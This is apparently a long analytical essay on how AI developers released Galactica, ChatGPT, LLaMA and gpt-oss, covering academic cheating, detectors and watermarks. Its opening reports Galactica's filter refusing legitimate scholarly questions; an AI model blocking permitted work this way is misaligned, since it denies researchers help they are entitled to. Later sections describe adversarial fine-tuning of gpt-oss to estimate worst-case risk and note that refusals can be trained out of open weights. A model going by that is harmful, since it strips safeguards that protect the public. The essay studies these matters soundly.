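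Finally, Snoswell and Burgess reported that the model produced toxic text while refusing politically sensitive questions. Its filter rejected queries on queer theory, critical race theory, racism and AIDS, although all are subjects of academic research. The evidence on bias is mixed. Taylor and colleagues tested models on pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. Galactica preferred the more stereotyped sentence in 60.5% of pairs (50% would mean no preference), compared with 67.2% for GPT-3 and 69.5% for OPT-175B, so it was probably less biased than either. But the team's test for toxic language scored continuations of only 20 tokens, which is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a request for a whole article defending a hateful claim.

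The complaint about the filter was strong because a filter that blocks words can't tell an insult from a study of insults. Taylor later acknowledged that its false alarms had offended people too.

### Was it misuse?

When the demo closed, LeCun tweeted that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it". He also linked approvingly to a post blaming people like Marcus for abusing the model and getting a useful demo removed. The Columbia blog post expressed doubt about this, with good reason. Some users did set out to produce offensive articles, and Taylor remembers many of them as malicious. But Black, Snoswell and Burgess asked about their own subjects, as a scientist naturally would with a science model, and whoever requested the article on Marcus was using a function Meta had advertised.

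Snoswell and Burgess compared Galactica with Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft shut down in 2016 after users provoked it into posting racist messages. Galactica, however, invented references without being provoked.

LeCun also argued that Galactica was a demo, not a finished product, and compared it to a driving assistant, which helps a driver who stays in charge. The comparison holds only for researchers who know the subject. A driver can see the car leaving its lane, but to a researcher who doesn't know the subject, a wrong formula looks much like a right one.

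Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president of AI research, made a similar argument in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). Pineau described a "low-key release" of a research project and said that people had wrongly expected a product they could use to write their papers. This is hard to reconcile with Taylor's account in the Lambert interview, according to which the team had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor that many scientists use to write papers, to build a "co-pilot for writing papers" on the model.

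The strongest part of the defence was that nobody had shown any harm. LeCun said at the time that people had mostly not misused language models as feared, and The Decoder noted that no flood of fake news had followed the release of comparable open models. *Who Killed Galactica* (Shabutdinov, 2024) quotes LeCun as later saying that language models had not hurt scientific publishing and had, if anything, helped it. He offered no measurements in that remark, such as a count of invented references in published papers or the hours reviewers waste on them. Harm that spreads as authors copy one another's references would also take years to become visible. The defence therefore shows that the critics had not demonstrated the harm they predicted, but it doesn't prove them wrong.

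### What Meta took down

Meta withdrew the demo, which was the easiest way to use Galactica, but left the model available. Its researchers announced that the demo would stay offline and that others could still use the models to reproduce the paper's results. According to the change log of Hugging Face's *galactica-120b* (2022), Hugging Face's staff switched off the box for trying the model on its site on 18 November. The files stayed up under a non-commercial licence, and the largest version runs on a single server. Chemistry researchers later trained the 6.7-billion-weight version further to make Hugging Face's *LlaSMol-Galactica-6.7B*, and in 2026 people were still downloading the largest version several hundred times a month.

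Whether closing the demo was sensible depends on whom Meta wanted to protect. Pineau said the company closed it so that people would not be "misled into using it". Closing a web page does that fairly well, since casual visitors are the people most likely to be misled, and those who can run a 120-billion-weight model probably know its limits. The closure did almost nothing to prevent deliberate fraud.

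Pineau's explanation may also be incomplete. Taylor told Lambert that the real reasons for the closure would astonish people, and that he wasn't sure he was allowed to discuss them. LeCun called the project "paused", but Meta set no public condition for reopening the demo and did not reopen it. LeCun blamed the critics for the demo's end, and Black replied that LeCun had killed it.

### The model, the claims or a missing trial

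ChatGPT, which OpenAI released to the public on 30 November, also made up facts and references but stayed online. Unreliability alone was therefore not enough to force a withdrawal in November 2022. Pineau maintains that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training.

Taylor's explanation is that Meta carried "reputational baggage", including memories of the 2016 US election, and that ChatGPT's chat window was a better format. He doubts that a better model would have saved the demo. Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, agreed that people distrusted Meta. In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (2022), he observed that Stability AI had released its image generator with few safeguards and met little criticism. He thought it reasonable to hold a large company with Meta's record to a higher standard.

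Reputation can't be the whole explanation, because Meta had launched another flawed demo only three months earlier. The press caught its chatbot BlenderBot 3 repeating antisemitic stereotypes and false claims about elections, yet Meta did not close it within days. Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025), in *Galactica’s dis-assemblage*, compare the two launches. Meta had documented BlenderBot's limitations in more detail and claimed much less for it. They attribute Galactica's quick end to the gap between what Meta promised, what the model could do and what people did with it. (They also argue that language models cannot generate strong new hypotheses, a claim that looks much weaker since OpenAI's mathematical results of 2026.)

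The best of the three explanations seems to be that people judge an error against what the developer has led them to expect, though two chatbots and a science model are too few cases to prove it. The biologist Carl Bergstrom, in an article reposted by World Culture Pictorial as *Why Meta's latest large language model survived only three days online*, said the root of the problem was that Meta presented Galactica as a place to get facts. The four disclaimers about hallucination on Galactica's website did not fix this. OpenAI also admitted in its announcement that ChatGPT gave false answers. The difference was that Galactica's disclaimers contradicted its headline claims, and users believed the claims.

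Ng wanted trials with limited access before any public demo. Such a trial might have shown how scientists reacted to invented references, and given the team time to lower the temperature, fix the filter and tone down the publicity. Hallucination itself would not have been a new finding, since the team had already measured and disclosed it. Releasing the smaller models first, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, would have been a poor substitute, because the public would have started with the least accurate ones. The smallest Galactica supplied the right reference only 7% of the time.

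The team had reasons for skipping this step. In a post-mortem that Willison (2023) reproduced, Taylor wrote that eight people had built Galactica, far fewer than worked on rival models, and that they were overstretched and released a base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions) "without checks". They wanted to collect scientists' questions to use when training it to follow instructions. They also wanted to be first, and Taylor told Lambert that they knew people might not be ready for such a demo, especially from Meta. A trial with a few hundred scientists could have supplied many of the questions, and a more representative set than the public provided, but it would have delayed them in a race with OpenAI. Meta was more cautious with its next major language model, LLaMA, and required researchers to fill in a form for it. LeCun gave the hostile reaction to Galactica as the reason.

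## ChatGPT from 2022: open release and the dispute over academic integrity

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, thirteen days after Meta closed its Galactica demo. The chatbot was free, with no waiting list or approval of individual users. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called it a "research preview" and listed its faults, beginning with its tendency to give plausible but wrong answers. ChatGPT could write a passable school essay in under a minute, and within weeks school districts were blocking it.

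### Learning by releasing

OpenAI justified the launch with a policy it calls iterative deployment, in which a developer puts each new system into ordinary use, learns from what people do with it, and applies the lessons to the next, stronger one. In the launch post, OpenAI said that experience with GPT-3 and Codex, a programming model, had helped reduce harmful and untruthful answers in ChatGPT. It also asked users to report bad outputs and offered up to $500 in API credits for the best feedback.

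Three months later, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* added the argument that releasing weaker systems first lets people and institutions experience them and adapt, so that nobody has to face a very powerful system with only "one shot to get it right". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can.)

In the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI's partners studied the larger versions before the public had them. Under iterative deployment, each model is itself a stage, and the review happens while the public is using it. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI came to see its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that GPT-2's gradual release was already iterative deployment. He has a point about the principle, but in 2022 OpenAI dropped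 the part of the 2019 procedure that gave outsiders time to prepare.

OpenAI had some reason to think that little preparation was needed. ChatGPT was a refined version of a model that had finished training in early 2022, and a closely related model, InstructGPT, was already available through the API. A patient student could have used InstructGPT to produce an essay, so in terms of marginal risk, ChatGPT added little ability. But a fourteen-year-old could now use the model without instructions, and for cheating that mattered far more than any improvement in the prose.

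The learning argument had a different weakness. OpenAI asked for feedback on harmful outputs and content filter errors. A clear, accurate essay about *Macbeth* is not a harmful output, and the student who hands it in has no reason to report it. Teachers could see the harm, but they weren't the ones submitting feedback.

Students' use of ChatGPT to plagiarize was foreseeable. Two days before the launch, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, published a lecture on his blog describing a way to invisibly mark the output of models like GPT. The first use he mentioned was preventing academic plagiarism. OpenAI's launch post did not mention schools or students.

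### The bill for the schools

OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks before the end of term at many American universities, when take-home essays are due. According to a 2023 post on the LSE's blog, which argued for a slower, evidence-based adoption of such tools in education, ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, while Instagram took two and a half months. Teachers had to rewrite assignments, work out rules and judge suspicious essays in the middle of a school year, without extra money or warning.

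The consent objection is that a research preview is an experiment, and the people who bore much of the burden had not agreed to take part. Users could choose whether to open an account, but teachers had no say in whether their pupils did. OpenAI gained feedback and publicity, while public institutions had to do the work of adapting.

OpenAI's Sam Altman replied in January 2023 that generated text was "something we all need to adapt to", Gizmodo reported. He compared it with the pocket calculator, which had led schools to change what they tested in mathematics, but conceded that ChatGPT was a more extreme case. The comparison supports his critics about as much as it supports him, because schools had years to decide when children should use calculators, which do only part of a mathematics problem, but only days to respond to ChatGPT, which could write a whole essay.

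Still, the objection applies more strongly to how OpenAI released ChatGPT than to the release itself. Some company would have put a good free chatbot online within a year or so, and schools would have had to adapt then. But OpenAI could easily have warned examination boards in the autumn, launched after the end of term, or had guidance for teachers ready on the first day. It published a preliminary guide for educators, along with a detection tool, only at the end of January.

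### Bans, and what replaced them

New York City's education department, which runs the largest school system in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on its networks and devices in the first week of January 2023. It cited harm to learning and doubts about the accuracy of the answers. Individual schools could ask for access. Los Angeles, Seattle and Fairfax County in Virginia had also blocked it, according to Gizmodo.

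Under a block of this kind, pupils with a phone or a computer at home could still use ChatGPT for homework, where most of the cheating would happen, while those who relied on school equipment could not. In May 2023 the city's schools chancellor, David Banks, ended the policy in an article for the education site Chalkbeat. He blamed "knee-jerk fear" for the ban and wrote that pupils would live and work in a world where they needed to understand such tools.

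Supporters of iterative deployment can count this as an institution adapting to a new technology in under five months, although the city had only given up a measure that couldn't work. Neither the city nor anyone else had found a way to tell whether a pupil had written an essay.

Most universities extended their existing honesty rules to ChatGPT instead of banning it. Harvard's guidance of January 2023 stated that the honour code forbade students to claim authorship of work they had not written, and that ChatGPT's own terms prohibited submitting its text without attribution. But according to The Harvard Crimson's *ChatGPT, Cheating, and the Future of Education*, instructors could adapt the guidance as they liked, and the guidance did not make clear what would happen to a student who openly acknowledged using the tool. Whether a given use of ChatGPT counted as misconduct could therefore depend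 on the course.

Some universities have since changed their assessments. The University of Sydney now divides them into supervised assessments, where staff can control the use of AI, and open ones, where students may use it. This avoids bans that staff cannot enforce. However, a long independent essay is no longer much evidence of a student's ability by itself, and supervised exams and interviews take staff time. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, wants universities to assess how students develop and defend their work. Goldbach, who used to build plagiarism detectors, points out that a hearing can examine the source of a copied paragraph, but a detector's score comes with no supporting evidence.

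### A detector launched and withdrawn

OpenAI released its own detector much as it had released ChatGPT. On 31 January 2023, it put a free text classifier online, saying it wanted to find out whether imperfect tools of this kind were useful. *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat* (O'Brien and Gecker, 2023) described the release as an attempt to curb ChatGPT's reputation as a cheating machine.

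The classifier was a language model that OpenAI had trained further on pairs of texts about the same topic, one written by a person and the other by one of several companies' models. In OpenAI's tests on a deliberately difficult set of English texts, it labelled 26% of the AI-written texts "likely AI-written" and wrongly gave that label to 9% of the human ones. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) warned that the classifier was very unreliable below 1,000 characters, performed much worse outside English, could be confidently wrong, and could be evaded by editing the text. It told readers not to base decisions mainly on the result.

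Take a class that hands in 100 essays, of which ChatGPT wrote 20. The classifier catches 26% of the 20, or about 5. It also flags 9% of the 80 honest essays, or about 7. A teacher who acts on its 12 accusations is wrong more often than right, and 15 of the 20 cheats get away with it. At these error rates, most accusations are correct only if more than about a quarter of the class has cheated. (Student essays may be easier or harder than OpenAI's test texts, so these are illustrative figures.)

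OpenAI took the classifier offline on 20 July 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy" in a note added to the original post. It had published that low rate on the day of the launch, and it gave no new measurements. Teachers may have reported false accusations, or OpenAI may have settled its question about imperfect tools by concluding that they were not useful. The classifier was easier to withdraw than ChatGPT because few people depended on it and it earned nothing.

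Demand for AI detectors continued after OpenAI withdrew its own. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* noted that universities had already run 65 million essays through a rival detector from Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company, in three months. If people had written all those essays, a 1% error rate would mean 650,000 false flags. Vanderbilt University applied the same rate to the 75,000 papers it had submitted to Turnitin in 2022, estimated about 750 possible false accusations, and switched the AI detector off in August 2023.

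### A watermark built and held back

Aaronson's method, a watermark, puts a signal into the text as the model generates it. Detection relies on that signal, whereas a classifier relies on style.

Suppose the model gives the word "big" a probability of 0.6 and "large" 0.4. Normally the software picks between them at random. Aaronson's scheme instead uses a secret key and the preceding few words to compute a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate. The software then picks the word with the highest value of *r* to the power 1/*p*, where *p* is the word's probability. If *r* is 0.5 for "big" and 0.7 for "large", the scores are about 0.32 and 0.41, so the software writes "large". Over many choices, each word still appears as often as its probability dictates, so a reader notices nothing. But the chosen words tend to have high values of *r*, which someone with the key can recompute for any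 text. These values average about one half in human writing and higher in watermarked writing.

This kind of watermark fails on predictable text and on short text. After "2 + 2 =", only one word makes sense, so the software must choose it whatever its *r*, and the choice carries no signal. Short texts contain too few choices to distinguish the signal from chance.

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had debated its watermark for about two years and that the watermark had been ready for about one. A person familiar with the project told the paper, "It's just a matter of pressing a button" (quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*). The Journal also cited internal documents that put the method's effectiveness at 99.9% for sufficiently long texts.

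In an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI confirmed that the watermarking method existed, called it highly accurate, and gave three reasons for hesitating. Anyone could defeat it by having another model reword or translate the text. It might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. And even a low false positive rate would mean many false positives across a large volume of text.

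The Journal's documents contain another reason. A survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found that people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one (extract in Willison, 2024). OpenAI also surveyed its own users, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. OODA Loop's summary, that nearly a third of loyal users "would be turned off", omits the condition about a rival. That condition matters because a company that watermarks its text when a rival doesn't could lose customers to that rival.

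OpenAI's public reasons are real, but they don't explain why it released the classifier and withheld the watermark. Editing could defeat the classifier too, as OpenAI said at the time. Its false positives were also much worse, and they affected people who had not used AI. A possible explanation is that the classifier was meant to detect text from every company's models, while the watermark would have exposed only OpenAI's customers. The evidence for this is circumstantial, and concern about wrongly accused students may also have weighed heavily. Google began watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot in 2024 without any visible loss of users, but teachers could not check for that watermark, so students had little to fear from it.

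Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make generated text identifiable by machine, which removes much of the competitive problem inside the EU. Anthropic said that its future Claude models would watermark their text everywhere, because it had no lasting way to limit the mark to one region (*How Claude's text watermark works*, 2026). On 5 October, OpenAI announced its own system, textGrain, which marks ChatGPT's text only in the EU but which API customers elsewhere can switch on (*Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, 2026).

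The published error rates are a long way from 99.9%. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, gives OpenAI's results for a detector set to flag 1% of unmarked text. Applied to the same class of 100 essays, on the generous assumption that all 20 cheats used watermarked ChatGPT, they compare with the old classifier like this:

| Detector | AI text caught | Correct flags (of 20) | False flags (of 80) |
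|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 2023 | 26% | 5 | 7 |
| textGrain, 200 tokens of psychology | 80% | 16 | 1 |
| textGrain, 400 tokens of psychology | 95% | 19 | 1 |
| textGrain, a quarter of the words changed | 17% | 3 | 1 |

The watermark is the much better tool when a student pastes in an answer unchanged, but it is nearly useless if the student spends twenty minutes rewording it. Detection rates also vary by language. In OpenAI's test across the EU's 24 official languages, the detector at its ordinary strength found 69% of marked texts in Spanish and 42% in Romanian.

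Even a correct detection may not settle a misconduct case. Anthropic warns that its mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, and many courses allow such editing but forbid submitting text Claude wrote. The Next Web (2026) objected that Anthropic had not published rates of false positives or missed marks, so a teacher could not know how much weight to give a result.

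Teachers can't currently use OpenAI's text detector to check students' work. OpenAI gives access only to research and academic institutions that study watermarks or how people understand them, although the public can already check images and audio. Aaronson told EUobserver that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*). OpenAI's caution is defensible given the error rates, but it did not apply the same caution to ChatGPT, which it released to everybody on the first day with a list of known faults.

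### Switching off a feature for an exam

Developers have made narrower concessions to schools. During China's national university entrance exam in June 2025, for which more than 13 million people had registered, several of the country's most popular chatbots, including Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi, stopped answering questions about photographs of exam papers. Users who asked why were told that the function was unavailable during the exam to ensure fairness.

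The measure was easy to carry out because the exam has fixed dates and the models were on the companies' own servers. It also avoided the problem that had troubled OpenAI, because the main competitors all adopted it at once and none gained customers by refusing. It may not have prevented much cheating. Candidates may not take phones into the hall, so the restriction mattered only if someone had already got one past the guards. It also doesn't prevent cheating on coursework, which students write at home over several weeks.

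In September 2025, Google was testing a "homework help" button in its Chrome browser. The button appeared when students opened pages on course websites, including quizzes, and used the image-search tool Lens to produce answers. Google paused the test after instructors complained that it had put a cheating tool inside their courses. Lens stayed in the browser, so students could still use it to cheat, but pausing the button may do some good, since a student who would never look for such a tool might well press a button that appears next to the question.

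### How much cheating, and how much harm?

Early evidence suggested that the alarm had been excessive. Education Week (2024) reported in April Turnitin's finding that the share of student work containing AI text had barely changed since August 2023. A Stanford survey of pupils at 40 American high schools found that the share admitting to cheating stayed flat after ChatGPT appeared. But the survey misses pupils who use a chatbot and don't consider it cheating, and Turnitin can count only the AI text its detector catches.

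The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, surveyed 1,041 full-time undergraduates for its *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* and found that 88% had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. Most used it to explain ideas or summarise articles, which many universities allow, but 18% had put AI-written text directly into their work.

Proven misconduct is much rarer. The Guardian asked British universities for their records in 2025 and found nearly 7,000 confirmed cases of cheating with AI in 2023–24, or 5.1 for every 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. In the survey, 18% of students said they had pasted in AI text, so there was about one proven case for every 35 such students. This ratio is rough because the two figures cover slightly different periods and some of the pasting was within the rules, but it suggests that the official count reflects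 how universities enforce their rules more than how students behave. More than a quarter of the universities that replied did not record AI cheating separately.

*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a "university examinations" system* (Scarfe et al., 2024) reports a blind test at the University of Reading. The researchers submitted answers written by GPT-4 under the names of 33 invented psychology students. Markers failed to flag 94% of the submissions and on average gave them higher grades than the real students received. The test was realistic because the exams were unsupervised and the markers did not know about the experiment.

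Goldbach gives the often-repeated figure that seven AI detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. The test dates from 2023, and some commercial tools have improved a great deal since. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran four detectors on nearly 2,000 human passages and machine-written counterparts. The best, made by Pangram, had error rates close to zero on medium and long passages, while an older open-source detector wrongly flagged a large share of the human writing. The passages were news articles, reviews, novels and similar texts, so the results may not apply to students writing in a second language.

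Better accuracy also cannot settle how to classify a human text that a model has lightly edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) explains that such a text can be classified as AI writing or as human writing with assistance. A detector that flags it is right under the first classification and wrong under the second, and the rules of the course determine which applies. AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) reports that American universities are turning away from detectors even as cheating with chatbots has become easier than ever.

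Cheating matters to a school mainly because a student who cheats may not learn. In randomised experiments, the effect on learning depends on how the tool behaves. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, assigned classes at a Turkish high school, nearly a thousand pupils in all, to practise mathematics with textbooks and notes only, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or with a version that gave hints but withheld answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but when those pupils then sat an exam without it, they did 17% worse than the textbook group. Pupils who had used the hint version did about as well on the exam as the textbook group. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less.

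A well-designed tutor can do better than that. Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, had 194 physics students at Harvard study one topic in class and another at home with a chatbot that the teaching staff had carefully scripted. The students learned about twice as much with the chatbot, and in less time. The experiment covered only two lessons, and the researchers tested the students immediately after each one, so we can't tell whether they remembered more at the end of the year.

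The effect also appears outside schools. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Assisted programmers did well if they had asked for explanations and badly if they had handed over the work.

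The default chatbot, which gives the answer when asked, therefore harms learning in some conditions. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that asks guiding questions instead. Students can switch it off at any time, so it helps those who already want to learn.

### Has cheating ever delayed a release?

No developer appears to have postponed the general release of a chatbot because students would cheat with it. The only government to interrupt ChatGPT early on was Italy's, which blocked it in the spring of 2023 over personal data and the protection of minors. Commercial pressure favored giving students more access. In April 2025, OpenAI offered American and Canadian university students its paid version free until the end of May, a period that included final exams.

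Delaying ChatGPT's release would arguably have achieved nothing. In November 2026 England's university regulator, the Office for Students, and the charity Advance HE published research with 244 staff and 91 students from at least 127 institutions. According to Goldbach, it found that a "significant proportion" of assessments were still unsupervised and that students could use AI to complete many of them to a high standard, sometimes in minutes. The sample was not representative, but if universities had not fixed this problem in four years, three more months in 2022 would hardly have been enough.

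That argument assumes schools would have used a delay no better than they used the years after the launch. They might have used it better, because a release date focuses attention more than a general trend does, and a detector or a teachers' guide could have been ready in time. It is more likely that academic integrity had little influence on the decision, because each act of cheating does limited damage, the student who cheats is also a satisfied user, and the harm falls on institutions that don't buy the product. No developer has published a level of harm to education at which it would hold back a model.

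## LLaMA and gpt-oss, 2023 to 2025: releases that cannot be withdrawn

OpenAI could have switched ChatGPT off on any day after its launch. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, which it meant to limit to researchers. The weights leaked about a week later, and Meta could no longer withdraw the model. OpenAI deliberately gave up the ability to withdraw gpt-oss in August 2025, when it published the model's weights after testing how dangerous a malicious user could make it.

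### How LLaMA got out

Meta reviewed researchers' applications for LLaMA case by case and let those it approved download the weights under a research licence. It wanted outsiders to work on known faults of language models, such as bias and false statements, and much of that work is easier with the weights than through a chat window. According to VentureBeat, somebody leaked the weights to the message board 4chan a week after the announcement. They also spread over BitTorrent, where users pass files directly to one another, so there was no central copy to delete.

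In June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and the senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They accepted that open models stop a few companies from dominating the field and let more people find and fix flaws. But they argued that Meta "should have known" LLaMA would spread, and had apparently made no meaningful assessment of that risk. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering the model through an API instead.

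The senators had little evidence of harm. They cited people who had used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot built on LLaMA that its makers soon took offline, partly because it gave false answers. They also pointed out that LLaMA would write a note posing as someone's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT refused. This is a fair complaint about casual misuse, but trained refusals would have done little to stop a determined fraudster, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

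VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI". A week later there were reports that Meta was preparing a version for commercial use, and that summer it published Llama 2 for almost anyone to download. The leak led Meta to drop the restriction instead of tightening it. The senators suspected that Meta had never much minded the leak, because its chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. Their suspicion is plausible, but Meta's later choices can't show what it wanted in February.

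### One copy is enough

A developer that offers a model through a restricted API can check every request and close an account that breaks the rules. If it lets approved people download the model instead, it checks each person once and then relies on all of them not to share the file. If each approved researcher had a 1% chance of passing the file on, the chance that nobody did would be 90% with 10 recipients, 37% with 100, and below 1% with 500. Better vetting reduces the risk from each recipient, but the research benefits depend on having many recipients. The students who rebuilt GPT-2 in 2019 needed a large amount of computing time, whereas leaking LLaMA required only an upload.

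Once a model's weights leak, access restrictions limit only the people who choose to follow them. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that bad actors would use the leaked model while the Stanford team withheld Alpaca's weights until it had talked to Meta. A restricted download can still make sense for a handful of partners, or for a few weeks before a planned open release, but it is a poor way to keep a model from the public permanently.

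### Marginal risk, step by step

The leak made it more urgent to know how much harm open weights add. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step method for measuring this added harm, compared with what people can already do using closed models, web search and older tools. Applied to disinformation, the steps are roughly as follows.

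1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A government with paid propagandists is a different case from one person flooding a public consultation with fake comments.
2. Establish the existing risk. Governments already employ people to write propaganda, and anyone can get passable text from a free chatbot.
3. List the existing defences. Social networks remove fake accounts, and email filters catch bulk messages whether a person or a machine wrote them.
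4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given the risks and defences already there. The clearest addition is privacy, because nobody monitors or bans a person who runs a model at home. Readers found many of GPT-2's news stories credible, but this doesn't show that open weights have made any campaign more successful.
5. Estimate how easily people can defend against the added risk. Websites can limit new accounts, and researchers can use open models to build detectors, although editing the text still defeats most of them.
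6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The estimate here assumes that finding an audience is harder than writing the text. For fake comments to a government agency that assumption fails, because the agency has to read whatever arrives.

On this analysis, open weights probably add little to ordinary propaganda and somewhat more to fake grassroots campaigns. Kapoor and colleagues rated seven published studies of different misuses against their steps and found six incomplete. Musser's 2023 analysis of disinformation, for example, covered the threat and the existing risk at least in part, but left out existing defences and evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study may still be right, but can't establish a marginal risk by itself.

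The added risk depends heavily on the harm. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models had already added considerable risk, since people can adapt them to depict a particular victim and run them on a laptop. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the added risk low, partly because defenders could use the same tools. That judgement depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, and on stronger models not drastically changing the balance between attack and defence.

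The method doesn't tell a developer whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it provides no way to weigh benefits against risks and can't account for unforeseen dangers. Its results also depend heavily on the choice of baseline. A developer that compares its model only with the strongest open model already available faces the same problem of many small steps that OpenAI faced with GPT-2.

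### The case for holding back the strongest models

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made the main opposing case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that openness had been good on balance for most software and most AI up to then, but expected that some models built soon would pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of openness. They argued that developers should not publish the weights of such models, at least at first, and proposed pursuing the same benefits by other means, such as staged release and special access for researchers and auditors.

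Much of the disagreement is about who has to prove what. Kapoor and colleagues assessed the cybersecurity part of this paper as one of seven studies and found that it neither accounted for the existing risk nor gave evidence of added risk. That criticism is reasonable for claims about the models of 2023, but it has less force against an argument about future models, which can't have caused any harm yet. Evidence gathered after an open release also comes too late to reverse the release. Still, to be usable, the argument needs a stated level of danger and a way to test for it before release.

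### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

On 31 January 2025 Sam Altman wrote, in a remark Willison reproduced, that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on releasing weights. The company planned to publish an open model in mid-July, but on 11 July Altman postponed it without a new date, saying that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". Gizmodo quoted him as explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quoted Aidan Clark, who led the research, as saying that the model "can't be deprecated".

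OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August 2025, about three weeks late. It was the company's first open language model since GPT-2, according to *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025).

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether a malicious user could train the larger model to reach "High" capability, the company's own threshold for serious danger, in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). To find out, OpenAI trained copies, which it did not release, to be as capable as possible at harmful tasks. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, reported that even these copies did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the threshold.

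The other question was about marginal risk, meaning whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but would not advance them substantially. They reported that these results contributed to the decision to publish.

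This was far better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. OpenAI tested a version of the model that an attacker might make, whereas ordinary safety tests cover only the version the developer releases. The fixed threshold also guards against the problem of many small steps, because it doesn't move when a competitor releases a stronger model. But OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the tests and had its own advisory group review them. The results also depend on the training methods of 2025, and people will be able to apply the methods of 2030 to the same weights. The tests did not cover fraud or disinformation.

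The gpt-oss release was also a fairly easy case. On the research organisation Epoch AI's index of general ability, the larger gpt-oss model scores 140.8 and Alibaba's Qwen3, published eleven days earlier, scores 145.8, although the margins of error overlap. Two days after gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which scores 150, and did not release its weights. Nobody has therefore seen whether a bad result would have made OpenAI withhold a model it badly wanted to release openly.

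### How far behind are open models?

The time gained by withholding a strong model depends on how soon an open model matches it. Researchers usually measure this gap by finding when closed models first reached a new open model's score. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 did about as well as a model from February 2026 on short hacking tasks and one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks.

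Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the most recent figure for cyber ability and puts the lag at six to seven months in October 2026, by which time the top open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates a longer lag in overall ability, about eight months for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

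| Date | Measured by | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | General (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

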